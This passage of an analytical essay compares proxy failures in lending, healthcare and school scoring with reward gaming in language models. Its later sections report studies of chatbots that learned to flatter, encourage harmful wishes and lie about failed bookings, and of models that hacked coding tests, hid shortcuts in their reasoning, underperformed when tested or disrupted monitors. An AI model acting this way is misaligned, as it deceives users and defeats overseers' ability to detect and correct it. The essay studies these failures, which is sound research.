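A lender's employees can also change the inputs to a score. Jagadeesan and colleagues discuss a close parallel in New York high schools, where teachers graded their own schools' exams and deliberately moved some students just over the pass mark. Results bunched there until the state reformed its grading procedures. Unlike borrowers trying to reach 620, the teachers knew the rule and controlled the scores. A loan officer who enters applicants' incomes and earns a bonus for each approved loan has much the same opportunity.

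### The lender as the optimiser

These cases are strong evidence that a proxy can fail when people have a reason to work around it. They are weak evidence about what trained models do, because a credit-scoring model takes no actions. It can't advise an applicant to rent an old account or persuade a loan officer to skip an interview, and training wouldn't reward it for either, since both make its predictions worse. An optimiser that games its proxy scores well on that proxy, whereas gaming by borrowers makes a credit-scoring model perform worse on its own measure as well as the lender's.

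An AI agent that games its reward is more like the borrower than the scoring model, because it acts and has something to gain. But borrowers and loan officers already want money and can understand a rule. Their behaviour makes it likely that a capable agent with a similar aim would find the same kinds of loopholes, but it is not evidence that training would give a model such an aim.

The strongest argument that the mortgage evidence tests the alignment claim is that lenders acted as optimisers. Investors wanted loans that people would repay, but they paid according to the measures they could see. Lenders optimised for the sale price and stopped doing the work that those measures missed. Nobody had to plan this, because a lender that skipped interviews had lower costs and could grow faster. Careless lending could therefore have spread even if no individual lender became more careless. Krueger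 and his co-authors found something similar in experiments with population-based training, where copying the best performers spread behaviour that ordinary training did not reward.

I think this is a fair reading of the organisation-level claim and a more serious example than the Bing bug, because the lenders kept the change that made things worse.

In Rajan and colleagues' theoretical model, though, investors aren't fooled. They expect the lender to stop screening, so they pay less for the loans. The loss comes from the lender throwing away useful information. The rating agencies' models did fail to adjust.

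Testing the learner-level claim would require a lender whose software decided which checks to run on each applicant and was rewarded in training for the sale price of the loans. If that software learned to skip the checks that investors couldn't see, without anyone having suggested it, a trained model would have gamed its proxy. In the mortgage market of 1997 to 2006, as far as these records show, people rather than software learned to skip those checks.

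## How scoring decisions shape the data that scores learn from

When a lender refuses someone who would have repaid, it never sees the repayment, so its records don't reveal the mistake. This problem, called selective labels, is the clearest case of a system's decisions distorting the data it learns from. By contrast, when lenders in the mortgage boom approved people who couldn't pay, the defaults eventually appeared in their records, and analysts could refit their models. Lenders that approved some applicants at random have shown that the distortion from refusals can be large, but they haven't shown that it grows with each round of retraining.

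### Twenty loans

Suppose 10% of the people in some group would default on a loan, and a lender approves any group whose estimated default rate is below 20%. The lender makes 20 loans to the group and, by bad luck, 5 of the borrowers default. The estimate is now 25%, so the lender stops lending to the group. It then collects no new repayment records from the group, so the estimate stays at 25% however often the lender retrains its model.

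If a group's true default rate is 10%, five or more defaults in 20 loans happen only about 4% of the time. But a lender that sorts its applicants into 200 such groups would make this mistake with eight or nine of them. The opposite mistake doesn't last. If a group with a true default rate of 30% starts with 2 defaults in 20 loans, the lender keeps lending and later defaults push the estimate up, so the remaining errors are mostly those that keep good borrowers out.

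The lender can correct the error by approving some people it would normally refuse. If it picks 25 more applicants from the group at random, it can expect about 2.5 more defaults. That makes 7.5 defaults in 45 loans, or 16.7%, which is below the 20% cutoff, so lending resumes. The actual number of defaults will vary, but the estimate falls below the cutoff about three times in four.

A cutoff of 20% makes sense if a good loan earns the lender 10 and a bad one costs it 40. By the lender's own estimate, the 25 extra loans would lose 62.5 in total. At the true default rate they would earn 125, but the lender can't know that in advance, and a myopic lender would never make the loans to find out. In this case, a lender that looks further ahead gets better data. *Optimal Information Acquisition Strategies* (2024) works out how an online lender should experiment with the amounts it lends. If the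 interest rate is fixed, the lender does best with a series of small experiments, each building on the results of earlier ones.

### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

Many lenders try to fill the gap with statistics instead, a practice called reject inference. How well this can work depends on why the lender refused people. Let *x* be an applicant's record, *y* whether they would repay, and *a* whether the lender approved them. The easier case is

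*P*(*a* | *x*, *y*) = *P*(*a* | *x*)

This means that, among people with the same record, approval was unrelated to who would repay. It holds if the lender decides by its score alone. It fails if, for example, a loan officer turns down people with court judgments against them and the model's data don't include those judgments. Approved and refused applicants with identical records then differ in a way the model can't detect.

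A lender that refuses every applicant of a certain kind has no repayment records for them, and giving extra weight to the records it does have can't replace the missing ones. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn that standard corrections often fail for this problem even when the data leave out nothing relevant. They propose using cases on which experts consistently agree. If loan officers nearly always refuse a certain kind of applicant, the model could treat those refusals as a sign of high risk. This helps if the officers are right but builds their mistake into the model if they are wrong.

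### Lenders that approved people at random

The best measurement of the gap comes from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. It approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally have refused. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of these applicants fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the customers Monedo had approved in the usual way. Most of its refusals were therefore probably right. Selective labels had made Monedo's applicants look much safer than they were, whereas the selective labels in the 20-loan example made good borrowers look risky.

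The random sample's 66% bad rate is too high for the sample to have come from the same mix of people as the 39,579 approved and 18,047 refused applicants in the data. Even if every refused applicant had defaulted, the overall bad rate would have been only 58%. The data probably include only some of the refusals, since Kozodoi and colleagues say that Monedo historically approved 20–40% of applicants. If it approved 30%, a bad rate of about 78% among those it refused would explain the 66%.

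Lenders usually test a new score on customers they have already approved, and the random sample let Kozodoi and colleagues check how accurate those tests are. One standard measure of a score is the chance that it ranks a random bad borrower as riskier than a random good one, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. Tests on approved customers typically missed the true value by about 0.12. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced this error to about 0.01 by including refused applicants and repeatedly simulating whether they would have repaid, using probabilities from an existing score.

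Reject inference did less to improve the score itself. If Monedo had used a model trained only on approved customers to approve the safest 20–40% of applicants, 23.9% of those loans would have gone bad. The best correction lowered this to 22.1%. Labelling every refused applicant as a defaulter raised it to 31.4%, because the model then learned to treat the lender's past refusals as defaults.

The paper also simulates the feedback loop, so a modelled loop can be compared with real records. In each of 500 rounds, a simulated lender scores new applicants, approves the safest, sees which of them repay, and retrains on everyone it has approved so far. The score improved rather than worsened as records accumulated, but it never matched a model that also had the outcomes of refused applicants. On average, the score's bad rate was 6 percentage points higher.

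| Error in the predicted bad rate when testing only on approved customers | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Simulated lender | 20.1 |
| Monedo's records | 3.6 |

The simulation overstated this error more than fivefold, at least compared with this one lender. The loop did less damage in simulations where the lender approved more people, which makes sense because fewer outcomes were missing.

*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger experiment, run with a phone-based lender in Nigeria, on how loans affect borrowers. The lender assigned 46,937 new applicants to two groups. It approved one group regardless of credit score, unless it suspected fraud, and applied its usual cutoff to the other. First loans were worth up to about $35, at interest rates of 15–22% a month.

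About three months later, the researchers surveyed 1,618 of the applicants. Automatic approval had led people below the cutoff to borrow about $30 more from the lender. It also raised their well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, mostly by reducing symptoms of depression, but had no large effects on income, spending or the ability to cope with a financial shock. In the surveyed group, 7% of loans ended in default and 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once, but these figures combine people above and below the cutoff, so they don't show how many refusals would have been mistakes. Repayment records also leave out the important effect on well-being, so a lender that retrains its scoring model only on defaults never learns that its loans reduced symptoms of depression.

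Lenders can limit the cost of experimenting with approvals by randomising only the close calls. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation* describes a method in which the lender decides clear cases as usual and approves marginal applicants with a preset probability. A South African lender had its loan officers approve randomly chosen applicants who had narrowly missed its usual standard. The borrowers benefited, and there was some evidence that the loans were profitable, which would mean the usual standard had been costing the lender money.

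### What happens when a bad record disappears

A low credit score could cause the missed payments it predicts, either by raising the borrower's interest rate or by leading lenders to refuse credit, which pushes the borrower into missing payments on other debts. One way to test this is to study people whose credit records have been deleted, because the deletion changes their access to credit but not their past behaviour.

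A lender in Chile offered lower instalments to customers who had defaulted, and also offered a clean public repayment record to those who owed more than an arbitrary amount. *The value of a good credit reputation* compares people on either side of that amount and finds that borrowers were willing to pay the equivalent of 11% of a month's income for a clean record. Those who received one used it to borrow more from other banks, but they also defaulted more. If the bad record had been causing default by shutting people out of credit, removing it should have reduced default. Other banks may have been right to treat the record as a sign of risk, or the new debts may have been more than people could manage.

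In the United States, credit reports stopped including public records other than bankruptcies in 2017. According to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, people who lost such a record were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits and card debt both rose by 6%. These modest changes suggest that the records had kept few people from getting credit. In parts of the market where the records had been common, credit shifted away from people who had never had one, presumably because lenders could no longer tell them apart from riskier borrowers.

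Ordinary lending data makes it hard to tell whether high interest rates cause default, because lenders charge the most to people they already expect to default. Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman avoided this problem in an experiment published in 2009, in which a South African lender set interest rates at random, some of them after the borrower had accepted an offer. They roughly estimated that 13–21% of default came from borrowers' responses to the terms of their loans, which included a promise of cheaper credit later for those who paid on time. Scores that raise interest rates could therefore plausibly cause some of the defaults that later scores learn from, but most default in that experiment had other causes.

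The evidence that refusals cause default is weaker. The Nigerian loans did little to improve people's ability to cope with a shock, and the Chilean borrowers did worse after regaining access to credit. Neither study directly measured whether refused applicants fell behind on debts they already had.

### Other lenders' records

Someone who is refused a mortgage may still have a car loan, and credit bureaus record whether they repay it. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) uses such loans to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid a mortgage. This is reasonable because, among people who did get a mortgage, default on other loans was closely related to default on the mortgage. The study finds that a widely used score predicted default 7–9% less well for minority and low-income applicants.

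A rival can also profit from another lender's mistake. *Invisible Primes* studies a large online lending platform that used information beyond the usual credit record. A traditional model would have been 70% more likely to refuse the platform's borrowers. The people who gained most had low scores and short credit histories but were unlikely to default, much like the group in the 20-loan example. *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (Blumenstock, Chioda and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar opportunity in Mexico, where purchases through a delivery app helped a lender predict whether people with no credit history would repay.

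The Mexican study also tested whether default is a good proxy for the lender's goal, profit. A model trained to predict profit made about as much money as one trained to predict default. The usual proxy therefore worked well for the lender, although it may not reflect borrowers' interests.

These results suggest that competition can weaken the loop if an outsider has different information and a reason to use it. If every lender buys the same score, they will all refuse the same people, and nobody will find out which of them would have repaid.

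### Health costs as a proxy for health

In lending, borrowers manipulate their scores, lenders' decisions determine whose outcomes they see, and loan prices may affect repayment, all at once. A bad proxy can do a lot of damage even without these effects, as happened with a hospital algorithm.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial score that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for a care programme. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, along with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital.

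The algorithm's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the cost of their care. Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether patients with the same score *R* had the same average outcome *Y* whatever their race:

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, white]

This was roughly true when *Y* was cost. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But it was false when *Y* was health, since at the threshold for automatic entry Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, probably because they had less access to care or because doctors treated them differently. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

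Replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold, would have raised the Black share of those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers trained new models on different outcomes, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% under the model that predicted total cost and 26.7% under the one that predicted active chronic conditions.

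Doctors could enrol other patients too, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with an expected 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled people at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most conditions within each band would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

The algorithm predicted cost, as its developers had trained it to, and nobody gamed the proxy. Predicting cost more accurately would not have removed the bias. The distortion also didn't depend on a feedback loop, since the gap in spending came from the health system and not from the score. Obermeyer and colleagues checked whether the programme had changed the health measures they were using and ruled out a large effect. The case is strong evidence that a flawed proxy can do harm on a large scale, but not that an optimiser will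 find and exploit the flaw.

### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Sometimes a prediction is supposed to change the outcome. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave its public schools a score estimating each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. Schools were meant to help students with a high-risk label first. If the help worked, those students would graduate on time and the prediction would turn out wrong. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) calls this a self-negating prophecy.

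Such success could make the next model's predictions too high. Suppose a group of students has a 70% chance of graduating, and extra help raises it to 80%. A model trained on these students predicts 80% for the next group like them, which is too high for them to receive Wisconsin's high-risk label. The schools then give the extra help to other students, and this group's graduation rate falls back to 70%.

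The scores ranked students well. About 97% of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, against 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. To test whether the labels affected graduation, Perdomo and colleagues compared students whose scores fell just on either side of a cutoff, since they were nearly alike except for the label. They estimated that a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points. An increase of that size would be valuable, roughly the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, so the data are also compatible with no benefit.

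*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that Wisconsin didn't tell schools exactly how to respond to the scores or systematically record what they did. As a result, nobody can say whether schools failed to help these students or gave them help that didn't work.

Any feedback loop in Wisconsin was probably weak, because the effect was small at best and reached the training data slowly. The state retrained its models every year, but it had to wait for students to finish high school before using their data. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 used students who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16, and scores are available for only the last three of those five groups.

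The scores consistently underestimated students' chances of graduating. This would happen if schools helped students graduate whom the model had expected to drop out, but the error was far too large for that to be the main reason. White students with an actual graduation rate of about 80% had scores of around 0.35, and a 5-point benefit would explain only a small part of that 45-point gap.

### Systems that select their own training data

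Selective labels also occur outside lending. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and content moderation. The problem arises in each because the model learns from cases that earlier decisions selected. The model does not need a goal or any representation of its own future data.

This makes the loop one of the easier findings to apply to general agents. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats lending and self-training language models as examples of the same process. One experiment uses a router, software that directs requests to different language models. The router's choices determine which responses it later learns from. If it stopped using one model for maths questions after a few bad answers, it would be in the same position as the lender after its 20 loans.

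Their mathematics shows how mistakes pass from one round to the next. The error in a retrained model has two parts:

new error = sampling error in the latest data + effect of the previous error on those data

In the simplest case, the second part is a fixed fraction *k* of the previous error. Over many rounds, the typical error settles at 1/√(1 − *k*²) times what the latest sample alone would produce. That is 2% more when *k* is 0.2 and 67% more when *k* is 0.8. At 0.8, a 95% confidence interval that ignores the inherited error contains the right answer only about 76% of the time. Gao and colleagues found in experiments that such intervals could be much too narrow, even after repeated retraining.

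The theory assumes that every kind of outcome can appear in the data, whichever model is in use. A lender that refuses an entire group breaks this assumption. Its error about the group stays the same because the lender gets no new data on its members.

All of this supports the organisation-level claim that retraining on a system's own logs can distort its predictions. Credit scoring provides no support for the learner-level claim that a model learns to act so that its future data are easier to predict, because training doesn't reward a scoring model for refusing people whose behaviour is hard to forecast. A lender could accidentally create that reward if it chose between scores by the default rate among the people each had approved. The strictest score would tend to have the lowest default rate, even if it was no better at telling good borrowers from bad.

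Correcting the error can be less expensive for a developer of general agents than for a lender. A developer can have a language model try thousands of maths problems using methods it has learned to avoid, and pays only for the computing. An agent that manages people's money is in a position closer to the lender's, because trying an action at random could lose someone their savings.

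## Direct tests on language models, and how general agents differ

Nobody outside YouTube or X can retrain those companies' rankers to see what the rankers have learned. Language models are easier to study because some developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A small team can train the same model under different rewards and compare the results. These experiments show that language models learn to game their rewards, and that they can learn to limit this to the people who are easiest to please. The evidence that they learn to change what people want is much weaker.

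### Thumbs-up from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, describe an early experiment of this kind. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already been through safety training. It talked with users simulated by other language models, which gave some replies a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the chatbot to make replies like the approved ones more likely, and repeated the process with the updated version. They note that companies train recommenders in much the same way, either by repeatedly deploying and retraining them or by using simulated users.

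| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Help with a booking | No mention that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | A good experience after doing it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users did it |
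| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

The chatbot learned these behaviours within a few rounds, and so did larger models from another family. Most of this is proxy gaming. Encouraging a user who already wants to take drugs doesn't give them a new desire. The advice setting comes closer to preference manipulation, because the users were undecided and the chatbot got better ratings after pushing them towards the act. But the researchers had decided in advance that the simulated users would enjoy the act, and they call this setup unrealistic.

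In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement and to give nearly everyone else good advice. It used background details about each user to distinguish the two groups, even when those details didn't say that anyone was gullible.

A made-up example shows why training would favour this. Suppose 90% of ordinary users approve of sound advice and 20% approve of encouragement, while for the 2% of users who are vulnerable the figures are 30% and 90%. Giving everyone sound advice gets 88.8% approval, and encouraging everyone gets 21.4%. Giving ordinary users sound advice and encouraging only the vulnerable ones gets 90.0%. A company that watched only average approval would see it rise by 1.2 points and have no reason to suspect a problem.

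Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the problem too. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the chatbot's test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues also used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but it then learned to discourage people from booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

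The screening also bears on the third alignment claim, about distorted data. In the therapy and political settings, the screening model rejected a large share of the conversations, so the chatbot trained only on borderline cases that passed. It still learned to produce replies that the screening model would have rejected. Screening therefore did not prevent the behaviour, although nothing suggests that the chatbot had learned to influence its own future data.

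### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Something similar happened with real users a few months later. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company thought this happened. Its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

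As in X's ranking formula, the weights matter. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If *w* is the share of the total weight that goes to the thumbs signal, flattery earns more when

0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* > 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*

which is true once *w* passes one third. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, but a modest change in them could reverse what training favours.

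OpenAI's usual checks included no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in the A/B tests liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see the problem in real use. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the earlier version.

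This is strong evidence for the organisation-level claim about proxy gaming, because the company kept a change that its metrics favoured and overrode people who had doubts. At Bing, by contrast, staff recognised that the better numbers came from a bug. The OpenAI case is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs signal alone, because the update bundled several changes and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Williams and colleagues' experiment partly addresses this by showing that user ratings alone can teach a model to flatter.

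OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This makes sense if people eventually tire of flattery, but optimizing over a longer period can also reward a system for changing its users. A chatbot could raise long-term satisfaction by giving better advice or by making people content with worse advice, and a satisfaction score alone would not distinguish the two.

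### Cheating on coding tasks

Language models also game rewards that involve no human judgement. When developers train a model to write code, they often score its code with automatic tests, and the model may find a way to pass them without solving the problem. Uuk and colleagues considered the evidence for such reward hacking to be weak for models available up to mid-2025. Developers have since published examples from their own training.

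In late 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that they had trained a model on documents about reward hacks, then on coding tasks from the company's real training. Once the model was hacking successfully in more than 2% of attempts, it also began to score worse on all six of their tests for other misbehaviour, such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this at the UK government's AI Security Institute, using publicly available models and programming-contest problems. Their models reliably learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour appeared in only some models and training runs. So there is now good evidence that models learn to exploit flawed tests, but mixed evidence that this makes them misbehave elsewhere.

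These results are evidence about the learner, because the training process itself strengthened the cheating. The mortgage market couldn't provide such evidence, since loan officers already knew what they wanted and could see how to get it.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts then fell by 61%, but the share of reward hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves increased by 26%, according to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks before the penalty, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 afterward, 46 of them unmentioned.

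This was a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model. In a similar Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions in the first run. Mentions of cheating were a proxy for cheating, and training reduced them while cheating increased. Training made solutions without the incriminating words more common because they scored better, so the model need not have intended to hide anything. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

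### How well chatbots persuade

Preference manipulation requires some ability to change people's minds. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around their judgement by deceiving them. Most experiments measure how far people's opinions move, which doesn't separate the two.

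Chatbots are good at changing people's opinions when told to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people had nearly 19,000 text conversations with chatbots or human persuaders. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and researched them in advance, raised agreement with a policy by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat about something else. Leading AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When people could donate part of a £1 bonus, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

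Speed and volume seem to explain much of the advantage. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

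Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Several models could strengthen or weaken belief in the theory, depending on their instructions. Telling them to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to try.

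Conversations like these are unusual outside experiments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

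The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 0.034. If people had been voting on a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by 1, an estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero.

One reason is that the chatbot seldom found an opening. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. To estimate the effect on people who did hear the arguments, Velez and colleagues divided the overall effect by the increase in the share of people who heard them:

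0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is only a fifth of the effect of one open conversation, so lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation. A passing remark in a conversation about household budgets is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. People whose earlier chats offered many openings heard more than twice as many arguments as people whose chats offered few, but their opinions moved no further.

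### What training would reward

In all three experiments, models were told to persuade, so the results measure how well they can persuade, not whether a model would learn to do so because it raised its reward. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise assesses harmful manipulation under misuse, alongside cyberattacks, and covers loss of control separately.

The experiment by Velez and colleagues contains some evidence about the incentive. People who received covert arguments were a little less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it to a friend, and more likely to see it as biased, although they hadn't used it any less during the eight weeks. If those stated intentions are a guide, training a chatbot to keep its users would make it less likely to argue with them about politics. The researchers also scored replies with a model that predicts what users prefer.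 Covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than openly persuasive replies to the same messages, so training on that score would weaken open persuasion, which was the kind that worked.

This fits what Williams and colleagues found and what happened with GPT-4o. Training a chatbot on approval rewards it more for agreeing with people than for changing their minds. Constant agreement might also change people, for example by making them more certain of their existing beliefs, but neither case provides data on that.

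Researchers are starting to measure such training pressures directly. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), the safety organisation Apollo Research and its collaborators introduce a framework for calculating which pressures make a given trait more common during reinforcement learning. A toy model gives the basic idea. If training copies replies in proportion to the approval they receive, then after *n* rounds

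odds of flattery = starting odds × (*a*/*b*)ⁿ

where *a* is the average approval for flattering replies and *b* the average for the rest. Suppose 5% of replies flatter at first, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.8. After ten rounds about 15% of replies flatter, and after 40 rounds about 85% do. A small advantage is enough, provided that training can see it. If a remark changes what someone wants next month and training scores each conversation separately, the remark earns nothing extra and *a* equals *b*. This is the language-model version of the myopic ranker.

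### How agents differ from recommenders

Recommenders differ from general agents in several ways that affect what we can learn about one from the other, and these differences don't all bias the comparison in the same direction.

A recommender can only choose among items that other people have made, whereas an agent can write something new for each person, lie about a booking or act through other software. Once moderators have removed a misleading video, no recommender can show it, but Williams and colleagues' chatbot found a new way to avoid bad ratings when screening blocked the old one. A recommender that behaves well is therefore weak evidence that an agent with the same reward would too. Feeds can also put a subject in front of someone every day without waiting for the person to raise it, which chatbots mostly can't do. Evidence from feeds may therefore exaggerate how much a chatbot can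 influence people on subjects they rarely bring up.

The horizon can also bias the comparison in either direction. A chatbot whose training scores one reply at a time has a shorter horizon than a recommender that a company keeps retraining on users' monthly activity, so slow changes in users' tastes under the recommender would overstate what the chatbot would learn. An agent that remembers past conversations and is trained on whether people renew their subscriptions would have at least as long a horizon as the recommender and many more ways to act on it. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no clear increase in harm compared with horizons of one or two steps. They suspect that their training method was too unstable to exploit the longer horizon, so this result is weak evidence about better methods.

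Agents can also learn more about a person from less data. A ranker infers tastes from hundreds of clicks and doesn't need a concept like loneliness, whereas a language model can detect from a few sentences that someone is lonely or easily led. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a theoretical paper on how AI shapes preferences, separates momentary wants from practical goals, long-term commitments and values. Clicks mainly reveal momentary wants, while people often tell a chatbot about the rest. Audits of recommenders are therefore likely to understate how precisely an agent could target vulnerable people. But knowing someone well doesn't guarantee influence. Many of Velez's participants gave the chatbot a profile written by the AI model they normally used, and the chatbot's covert arguments still had little effect.

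Shah's main objection to using recommenders was that they repeat what has worked and don't plan in new situations. The experiment on simulated approval doesn't fully answer this objection, because the chatbot came across its harmful replies by chance and training then reinforced them. But what it learned in one setting often carried over to others, such as from one kind of harmful wish to another. A ranker that has learned to favour misleading thumbnails does only one kind of task, so the habit can't spread to other kinds. Tests on recommenders will therefore tend to underestimate how widely a bad lesson can spread, and they can't show whether a system would invent a manipulative plan that its training had never rewarded.

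An agent may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological risks, so developers already treat this as something to check. An ordinary ranker processes an auditor's bot like any other account with the same history. An audit of a feed is therefore more trustworthy than an equally thorough audit of an agent, and anyone who judged from experience with feeds would trust agent audits too much. Tests can also miss bad behavior when awareness plays no part. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users passed standard tests because they didn't include the kind of users it targeted.

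Finally, feeds and chatbots differ in who sets and corrects the objective. On a feed, engineers choose the weights and can change them, as Facebook did with the angry emoji. A chatbot's behaviour depends on its developer's reward signals and system prompt as well as on what each user asks for. This has made some corrections quick. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic model within days, while YouTube took about four years to move beyond watch time. Companies may therefore fix a flawed proxy faster in a chatbot than the history of feeds suggests, at least when the fault is obvious. But past success in correcting feeds could also make agents seem easier to correct than they are, because a ranker can't interfere with the people correcting it. Some of the models that Golechha and colleagues trained showed signs of disrupting their monitors.

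### Chatbots that recommend and feeds that generate

The line between the two kinds of system is also becoming less clear. In 2023, Chai Research, a company that runs companion chatbots, described a system that generates several possible replies and sends the one with the highest predicted engagement. This is ordinary ranking, except that the system writes the items it ranks. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, average conversations became up to 70% longer. As with a feed, longer use doesn't show whether people were better off.

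Some recommenders, such as Kuaishou's OneRec, have become more like language models. Language models can also assess the content of posts, as in the experiment that moved hostile posts up and down on X. A ranker of this kind still can't write posts, but it could learn which arguments appeal to which users, so the two kinds of system are becoming closer in how well they model their users.

In 2026, Velez and colleagues built a mixed system, a chatbot modelled on products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that included a personalised daily digest of news. After five weeks, a third of the group had encountered an argument about basic income. The researchers then put an economics story in everyone's digest and added suggested topics about money and the economy to the home page. Three weeks later, 60% had encountered such an argument. The researchers estimate that reaching that many people at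 the earlier pace would have taken 11 more weeks.

Like a recommender, the digest and the suggestions brought up subjects that people wouldn't have raised themselves, and the chatbot then supplied the argument. The researchers designed both parts, but a company that trained the two together on long-term engagement could, in principle, end up with a system that learned to bring up subjects so that it could change people's views on them. None of the experiments described here has tested such a system on real users. Training would reward this behavior only if changing people's views kept them coming back, and the small drop in people's willingness to keep using Velez's chatbot suggests that covert political argument wouldn't keep them coming back.

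### Whether the older systems are still needed

If researchers can test language models directly, they have little further use for recommenders and credit scores in studying learner-level proxy gaming. Training a model, changing the reward and training it again shows what the learner does far more clearly than a decade of click data could. Researchers also don't have to argue that a ranker and an agent share the same mechanism.

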